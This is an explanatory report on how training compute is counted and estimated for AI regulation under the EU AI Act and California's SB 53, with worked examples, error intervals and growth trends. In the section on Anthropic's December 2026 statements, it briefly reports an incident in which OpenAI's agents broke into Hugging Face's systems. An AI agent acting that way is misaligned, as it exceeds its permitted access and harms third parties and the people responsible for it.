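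Compute counts can also differ by a factor of two depending on how the multiply-and-add step is counted. Chips usually carry it out as a single instruction, and some of the software that developers use to measure their programs counts it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chipmakers usually do so when they state peak speeds. A developer relying on software that counts it as one would report Llama 3.1 405B at 1.9 × 10^25. A model whose true total was 1.6 × 10^25 would be reported at 8 × 10^24 and appear to fall below the EU threshold.

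### What belongs in the total

The Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed public rules on which compute to count. They do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. The Act's 10^25 threshold refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. SB 53 addresses this in one sentence, which covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

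| Type of compute | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Frontier Model Forum | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | No explicit rule | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
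| Abandoned experiments or branches | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Models merged into this one | Included | Included if the developer then trains them together | No explicit rule |
| Tests of the finished model | Excluded | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

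Reinforcement learning is harder to count than pre-training because the model first has to produce the attempts it will learn from. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, for a single forward pass, and training on it takes six more. If the developer generates many attempts and trains on only a few, generation can take more compute than training. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers the attempts or only the updates to the model. The Commission's general rule would cover both. The Commission excludes the compute for training a separate reward model, which scores the attempts, but has no explicit rule for the compute used to run one.

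Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used for all 100, since the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The exclusion for public synthetic data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the internet can't tell which of it came from a model, let alone how much compute was used to generate it. But the exclusion also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data, since doing so can lower their compute count.

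There is more disagreement about whether to count abandoned work. The Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission excludes failed experiments and exploratory research that improved the model only by teaching its engineers something. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project used, including discarded branches. That makes it harder for a developer to hide part of a project by relabelling it as an experiment. But the total then measures how much compute the research took, so an inefficient team could cross the threshold while an efficient team with a stronger model stays below it.

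These rules do not clearly cover some cases. Suppose training becomes unstable and the engineers resume from a copy of the model saved two days earlier. The two lost days contributed nothing to the final parameters, so the Forum's principle would seem to exclude them. A count based on total chip-hours would include them unless someone subtracted them.

Counting rules give the most divergent totals for models trained by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training the teacher may have taken many times more compute than training the student. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models as uses of compute that existing metrics miss. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting the teacher, and reports that a draft of the Commission's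 guidelines did so. The final text excludes the teacher's training but counts the forward passes in which the teacher generates private training data. *Practical Principles* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of distillation, so a rule that included teachers would put its total above 3.3 × 10^24.

If a teacher's compute isn't counted toward its student's total, a developer could put most of its compute into a teacher it never releases and sell a student that falls below the threshold. The main objections to counting it are practical ones. The teacher may belong to another company that doesn't disclose its compute, and a teacher used to train 20 students would have its full compute counted 20 times. A legislature could count teachers only when the same company trained both models, which would address the missing information but not the repeated counting.

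The Commission's guidelines are unclear about distillation within one company. They treat any later development of a model by the same provider as part of the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. A small model distilled from a provider's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model might therefore legally count as part of the large model. If it is a separate model, the exclusion for teacher models applies and its compute count may be tiny.

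Merging models can also change the total abruptly. A developer can average the parameters of two models with almost no compute, but the Commission adds the training compute of both, so two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If both began as copies of the same pre-trained model, it would be sensible to count the shared pre-training only once, though the guidelines do not specify this. The Forum counts separately trained models as one only if the developer trains them further as a unit. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that checks its answers would remain two models, each with its own total.

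### An invented model on both sides of 10^25

Suppose a firm trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are synthetic. An older model with 200 billion parameters generated 4 trillion tokens, and the firm kept the best and published none. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the firm trains it on 1 trillion of them.

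| Computation | Working | FLOP | Parameter updates only | All contributing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the chosen attempts | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 4 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Generating the synthetic text | 2 × 200 billion × 4 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
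| **Total** | | | **9.0 × 10^24** | **1.14 × 10^25** |

This model is 10% below the EU threshold if we count only the compute used to update its parameters, and 14% above it if we count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. Both definitions are reasonable. The Commission's guidelines use the narrow one for models without systemic risk and the broad one to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, so the firm would have to notify the Commission.

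If the firm published all 4 trillion synthetic tokens, the broad total would fall to 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the model itself hadn't changed. A rule that counted whole projects would raise the total to about 3.3 × 10^25 if the firm had used 1.5 × 10^24 on an abandoned run and 2 × 10^25 on training the older model.

### The 10^23 criterion and modified models

The Commission also uses a lower compute threshold to identify general-purpose models. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then meet the basic obligations in Article 53. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic and non-profit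 research groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The Commission supports its threshold of 10^23 FLOP with eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold while one with 3.8 billion does not, because the smaller model was trained on 11 times as much data. The highest figure is the least certain because it is calculated from 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. At DeepSeek's implied utilisation of 33%, it would be about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

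The criterion is only indicative. A system that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be one.

The Commission also uses training compute to determine who is responsible for a modified model. As an indicative rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed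 threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may now be large enough. Read literally, the rule also leaves gaps. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the combined total passes 10^25. The second company does not become a provider, because its addition is only 31% of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. Three companies that each added 30% to the previous model would more than double the original compute without any of them becoming a provider. The Commission could still point to the underlying test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

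SB 53 has no such fraction. A model's total includes the original run and the changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a small company lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the small company used very little. The company is therefore probably not a frontier developer, though the wording is ambiguous.

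### Accepted error and notification

The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the total is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Forum's 5% allowance covers only shortcuts in the formula, such as ignoring small components of the model. SB 53 doesn't specify a margin of error or an estimation method.

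With a 30% margin, any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could have a true value on the other side of the EU threshold. The invented firm could have forecast 9.0 × 10^24 in good faith before training and been within 30% of the eventual 1.14 × 10^25. Training compute for the largest runs grows by 30% in roughly two months, so the margin matters much less than whether a rule includes teacher models.

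Providers must estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins, and an estimate above 10^25 starts the two-week period for notifying the Commission. If the estimate is lower, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute for as long as they develop the model, including after release, because later training by the same provider adds to the same total. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method and any approximations. Providers submit it through a secure EU platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply.

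## Estimating runs that developers do not disclose

Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, rarely publish the figures needed to calculate training compute, so outsiders have to rely on news reports, prices, power figures and test scores. Epoch AI, the source of most public estimates, attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. It expects its best-documented figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, and its worst-documented ones within a factor of 31.

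### Parameters, data and chips

If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, it looks for the number of active parameters and training tokens and multiplies them as the developer would. It prefers this method to a hardware estimate, which usually requires guessing utilisation.

For a hardware estimate, the analyst needs the total chip-time, the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch assumed that a large company would by then have used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation:

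2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so a wrong guess about utilisation has a limited effect. The number format can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format, which Epoch estimates could change the answer by a factor of four. When a developer doesn't name its chips, Epoch may infer them from the company and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used the TPUs it had at the time.

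These errors multiply, though independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an analyst's 90% intervals extend by a factor of 1.5 either way for the number of chips and the duration, and 1.3 for the utilisation. If all three estimates were too high by those factors, the total would be 2.9 times too high. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, in which case the 90% interval for the total extends by a factor of about 1.9 either way.

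### Cost and power

An analyst who knows what a run cost can divide the cost by the rental price of a chip-hour to get chip-hours, then continue as in a hardware estimate. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (Mollick's note, reproduced in Willison 2025). A cost of $30 million, at $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, implies about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while $80 million, at $2 per hour and 50% utilisation, implies about 7 × 10^25. These estimates differ by a factor of nine, and both are consistent with Anthropic's statement.

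Total spending is a much worse guide to the size of a single run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $175 million at $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, less than 2% of that sum. Much of the rest pays for inference and experiments. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that "these companies are throwing a lot of total compute at experiments."

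Power has the same weakness. Epoch's database includes a formula for the power a training cluster draws:

power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

Multiplying an H100's 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and about 1.08 for cooling and other losses gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site can therefore power about 73,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 2.2 × 10^26 operations. As with Colossus 2, though, the owner may have used the site for other work. The share of a company's chips that its AI laboratory uses may also be unknown. Epoch AI's "first-pass guess" is that Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory each use half of their parent company's compute.

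### Test scores and loss

When an analyst has almost no information about how a developer trained a model, the model's performance may be the best remaining evidence of its training compute. Epoch collects models with known compute and benchmark scores, and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks. To check the result, it hides some scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable.

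Estimating a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores only works if its developer gets about as much performance out of each operation as the developers of the reference models. A developer that needs a third of the usual compute for a given score will appear to have used three times as much as it did. Epoch tries to limit this error by choosing reference models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models that were roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. But the closed model's efficiency is unknown, so the choice is partly a guess.

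Figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, released in December 2026 show how far scores can mislead. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives pre-training losses for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on an Anthropic version of Epoch's index of general capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
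| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, which suggests similar pre-training. But an analyst estimating compute from benchmark scores would assign far more to o1, and would also rank GPT-4.5 below o1 even though GPT-4.5 had more extensive pre-training. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in scores. It also uses compute, but it may not raise scores at the same rate per operation as pre-training.

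Loss tracks compute more closely than test scores do, and in November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures for models from GPT-2 onwards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If an outsider estimates the recent model's compute from these figures using the simple power law, an exponent of 0.05 implies 37 times GPT-4's compute, or about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, while an exponent of 0.1 implies only six times as much, or 1.2 × 10^26. Both estimates assume that OpenAI's methods had not improved since GPT-4, but OpenAI credits research as well as compute. Comparing companies is even harder because loss also depends on the data and on how each developer splits text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

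### How large the errors are

Epoch's labels describe 90% intervals. It assigns them according to how much the analyst had to assume:

| Evidence | Stated 90% interval | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reported compute, or reported parameters and data | Factor of 3 either way | What the developer included |
| Reported chips and duration, with utilisation assumed | Factor of 3 | Utilisation |
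| Reported chips and duration, with a further ambiguity | Factor of 10 | Number format or chip type |
| Credible ranges for unreported chips and duration | Factor of 31 | Nearly every input |
| Benchmark scores | None stated | Efficiency of the closed model |
| Cost, power or loss | None stated | Share spent on the run; changes in method |

The confidence label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's recorded compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label indicates. Epoch AI says only that compute estimates based on benchmark scores are more speculative than most others.

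The usual figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is in the factor-of-31 category because OpenAI has not disclosed the run and Epoch relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. Taken literally, the interval runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU threshold and California's. In June 2025, Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, which corresponds to 100,000 H100s running for about four and a half months at 40% utilisation.

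Policy discussions often drop the interval and treat a model as above a threshold if its estimate is. It is more informative to calculate the probability of a crossing. Errors in compute estimates are multiplicative, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. If E is the estimate, T the threshold and k the factor that defines the 90% interval, then

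P(true compute > T) = Φ(1.645 × ln(E/T) / ln k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, found in any spreadsheet. Take an estimate of 2 × 10^26, a threshold of 10^26 and an interval of a factor of four either way. The ratio ln 2 / ln 4 is 0.5, so the formula gives Φ(0.82), or about 79%. An estimate of 5 × 10^25 with the same interval gives about 21%. Other combinations give these probabilities of being above 10^26:

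| 90% interval | Estimate 5 × 10^25 | Estimate 2 × 10^26 | Estimate 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimate 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 15% | 85% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Factor of 4 | 21% | 79% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Factor of 10 | 31% | 69% | 86% | 95% |
| Factor of 31 | 37% | 63% | 77% | 86% |

With a factor-of-k interval, an analyst needs an estimate k times the threshold to be 95% sure that a model is above it. If k is 31, the estimate has to be 3.1 × 10^27 for a threshold of 10^26. The GPT-4 estimate is twice the EU threshold, so with the same interval the chance that GPT-4 exceeded it is only 63%. The true probability is probably higher, because the label is a broad category and an analyst who knows what hardware OpenAI could have had in 2022 can rule out the extremes.

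### Errors that many estimates share

The formula works for one model at a time, but for a list of models it also matters whether the errors are independent. A wrong report about one company's cluster affects only the estimate for that company's model. But an analyst who assumes 40% utilisation everywhere, when the real average is 30%, overestimates hardware-based figures by a third on average. Benchmark estimates all use the same reference models and fitted curves, so efficiency gains since those models came out make all the estimates too high. Counting conventions can also cause shared errors. For example, Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from its main total, so that total can be lower than the count under California's law.

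Suppose a legislature wants to know how many of ten closed models a 10^26 threshold would cover, and the estimate for each is 8 × 10^25 with a factor-of-four interval. Each model has about a 40% chance of being above the threshold, so the expected number is four. If the errors are independent, the answer will usually be between two and six. If the errors are entirely shared, the threshold has a 60% chance of covering none of the models and a 40% chance of covering all ten. The errors in real estimates are partly shared, and adding more models estimated in the same way does little to narrow the range.

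Errors shared by all the estimates distort growth rates less than they distort the estimates themselves. If every figure is twice the true one, the factor of two cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next. The error doesn't cancel if it changes over time, which can happen when developers move compute into kinds of training that the estimates omit.

### What is known about closed models from 2026

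No outside estimate of training compute with a stated method and interval appears to exist for any leading closed model of 2026. Epoch's publications that November covered Anthropic's spending and the abilities of two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the compute used to train either model. Leaks have given relative sizes at best. Draft announcements that Anthropic accidentally exposed in March described Claude Mythos as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A larger model usually takes more compute to train, but nobody can say how much more without knowing the number of training tokens.

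The most reliable information comes from Anthropic itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports a statement made on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees safety as the company scales up its models. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took far less.

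McCandlish concluded from this that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also argued that progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow, as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. In his view, compute remains an important foundation, but regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

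He also said that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT之家 gives no compute figure for the OpenAI models involved, and McCandlish said he could not know other developers' training data.

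Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He acknowledged that releasing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

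He gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. "Most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. The counting method matters for any model close to the threshold. In the previous section's invented example, counting all contributing compute gave a total 27% higher than counting parameter updates alone. With the same gap, a model at 8 × 10^25 on the narrow count would be just above 10^26 on the broad one, and heavier use of reinforcement learning would widen the gap.

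Kaplan repeated the claim the same day when replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits based on pre-training loss. Kaplan and the man who made the claim earlier both work for Anthropic, so the repetition adds no independent support. Neither IT之家 report includes compute totals from another laboratory in response. OpenAI's disclosure the month before consisted of loss figures.

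Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, criticised the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold as a burden on smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. The article gives no source for the 10^27 figure and names no model.

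The two claims differ by at least a factor of ten, but both could be true, because Sacks may have had other companies in mind. If Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 is right, xAI was at nearly half of 10^27 in early 2025, and at fivefold growth a year a successor would have passed 10^27 within about six months. Both speakers also had a stake in the threshold debate. A high figure for leading models makes a threshold of 10^25 look excessive, while a low one makes 10^26 look ineffective. McCandlish's claim is stronger evidence about Claude, because he was describing his own company's models and Anthropic has the training records, but it is not evidence about the compute used for OpenAI, Google or xAI models.

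Earlier estimates for Claude are roughly consistent with his statement. The cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested training compute of between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.4 × 10^25. Anthropic said at the time that future models would be "much bigger", but a model could use three times the middle value and still be below 10^26. The overestimates would have come from applying the industry's trend to Anthropic. Fivefold annual growth from 2.4 × 10^25 gives 2.7 × 10^26 after 18 months. With a factor-of-four interval around that figure, an analyst would have put the chance of a mid-2026 Claude model exceeding 10^26 at about 88%.

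### How secrecy biases the data

Models are missing from public datasets for systematic reasons. Many of the most capable models are missing because their developers treat compute as a trade secret, while small models are missing because nobody documents them or considers them notable. Epoch AI warns that its projected counts of models above a given threshold are likely to be too low once the frontier has moved well past that threshold.

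Developers also choose when to disclose. A company raising money may want to advertise a huge cluster, and one that wants to look efficient may prefer to publish a low cost. Data collected from these announcements will overrepresent both extremes.

Analysts can leave closed models out or estimate their compute, and both choices have drawbacks. When Epoch compared Chinese and other models in January 2025, it had no compute figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other important models. It inferred 11 figures from benchmark scores because it judged that they would improve the analysis, but kept them out of its main dataset. If a researcher uses these figures to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, the correlation will look stronger than it is, because the figures were derived from those scores. Epoch therefore tells users to exclude them from that kind of analysis. Estimates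 made by extrapolating the compute trend are similarly circular when used to measure growth.

Overestimating the compute of closed models also distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. If a developer reached some level of performance with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and analysts estimate 1.5 × 10^26, the developer appears to be only a third as efficient as it is. A legislature that relied on this estimate would expect a fixed threshold to stay useful for longer than it will.

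### What confidential reporting could repair

A law could require developers to report their training compute to a regulator without publishing it, and the largest gain would be in accuracy. The European Commission accepts figures within 30%, so a reported total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP means a true value between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26. The model would then certainly be above 10^26, whereas an outside estimate with a factor-of-four interval gave a probability of 79%. The Commission should already have such figures for models above 10^25 FLOP that developers have notified it of under the AI Act.

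California collects less. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the items that the law requires in a transparency report, and a compute total is not among them. But according to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text* for SB 53, large developers already send the state confidential risk summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. The legislature could add a compute figure to those summaries without creating a new system.

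In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This differs from the compute used to train a model. The panel also proposed independent testing and verification at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verifiers with access to a developer's logs could check a compute total as part of that work.

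If developers had been required to report only training runs of 10^26 or more, California would have received no reports on most of the Claude models released in 2026. The reporting threshold therefore has to be well below the threshold for heavier duties. Alternatively, each large developer could report its five largest training runs every year, whatever their size. The law would also have to specify how to count compute.

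Confidential figures do not directly help researchers outside the government. A regulator could publish the number of models in each tenfold band of compute, but there are so few developers at the top that readers might be able to identify the only model in a band. It could more safely compare the confidential totals with outside estimates and publish the average error. If outside researchers had overestimated closed models by a factor of two on average, they could then correct those estimates. The regulator would still have no totals from a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in its jurisdiction, and would have to estimate those runs from chips, power and test scores, as outside researchers do.

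## Extrapolating the growth of training compute

A legislature that wants a compute threshold to last five years has to guess how large training runs will be by then. The usual method is to collect estimates for past models, fit an average growth rate and assume that it continues. The best-known estimate of that rate, from Epoch AI, is fivefold a year.

### Fitting a growth rate

Growth by a constant factor each year makes a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of compute against release date. Researchers fit the line

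log10(training compute) = a + b × (release date in years)

by choosing the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The slope b is the number of factors of ten that compute gains in a year, so the yearly growth rate is 10^b. For frontier language models, Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.7, and 10^0.7 is about 5. Compute then doubles every 5.2 months.

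Two models are enough to estimate a rough growth rate, but the result depends heavily on which two are compared. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI released 23 months later. That is a 22-fold increase, or fivefold a year. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok-3, and Epoch's estimate for it, inferred from benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 1.8-fold a year.

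The GPT-4.5 estimate may be too low. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters. If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI achieved it, the growth rate is 3.2-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold, so one disputed estimate can substantially change a rate calculated from two data points.

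A growth rate fitted to dozens of models depends much less on any one of them than a rate calculated from two. Measuring over a longer period also reduces the effect of errors. If the compute estimate for the later of two models is off by a factor of three, the yearly growth rate is off by a factor of 1.7 when the models are two years apart, but by only 1.25 when they are five years apart.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for its figure. The interval covers uncertainty about average growth since 2020. It is not a forecast range, because it doesn't account for the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down.

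### How the sample and the period change the answer

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted trend lines to the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. After 2010, as deep learning spread, it doubled about every six months. They also identified a separate group of large-scale models, starting in late 2015, that companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than was typical. Compute in that group doubled about every ten months.

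Training compute thus grew more slowly among the large-scale models than in the sample as a whole. If an analyst fits one line through all the models after 2010, the jump in late 2015 makes the line steeper. Treating the large-scale models as a separate group makes the jump a one-off change of level and leaves a gentler slope. Although the two slopes come from largely the same data, over three years the steeper one gives 64-fold growth and the gentler one 12-fold.

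An earlier OpenAI analysis, Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and Compute* (2018), found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. It covered only the largest training runs of their time, from 2012 to 2018. Compute can only rise in a sample of record-setting runs, and during those years developers moved from a few graphics chips to large clusters.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
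|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems | 1950s to 2010 | 1.5x | 20 months |
| Largest runs, OpenAI's analysis | 2012 to 2018 | about 12x | 3.4 months |
| Milestone systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4x | 6 months |
| Large-scale models only | Late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| All notable models, Epoch AI | Since 2010 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Frontier language models, Epoch AI | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

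The 4.4-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* and covers all notable models in the database, whether or not they were near the frontier. The fivefold rate, also from Epoch, covers only language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. This second sample is better for estimating how large the biggest training runs will be. But it excludes any model that a developer deliberately keeps small, however capable, so the fivefold rate can't show a move towards smaller models at the top of the market.

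Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that in the two and a half years since GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used over 50 times as much as GPT-4. The models with the most compute had kept to the trend, but they often weren't the best.

A slowdown would also take time to show up in the published rate. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year for five years from 2020 and then stopped growing, and that the sampled models are spread evenly over the period. After one flat year, the fitted rate would still be 4.4-fold a year, which is inside Epoch's interval. After two flat years, it would be about 3.6-fold.

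Epoch's dashboard still gave fivefold annual growth on 5 November 2026. But leading developers released almost no compute figures for their 2026 models, and an Epoch summary that cites data from July 2026 still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the fivefold trend, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. The dashboard figure doesn't show whether nobody did, or whether a company did and outsiders can't tell.

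### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue this pattern. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

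Epoch explains that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

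Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. An older recipe might cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, since it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

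This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 for an even better result. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and needs more experiments, as well as training tasks that take months to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Epoch inferred this explanation from OpenAI's circumstances, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

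Epoch counts only the final training run, and by that measure GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a rule that counted all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments, would probably rank GPT-5 higher.

### Checking the prediction for GPT-6

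Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million would rise to $200 million in eight months and $2 billion in a year, so the cheap gains from post-training would soon run out. Epoch acknowledged that shortages of data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent the increase, and that any return to the old trend might be brief.

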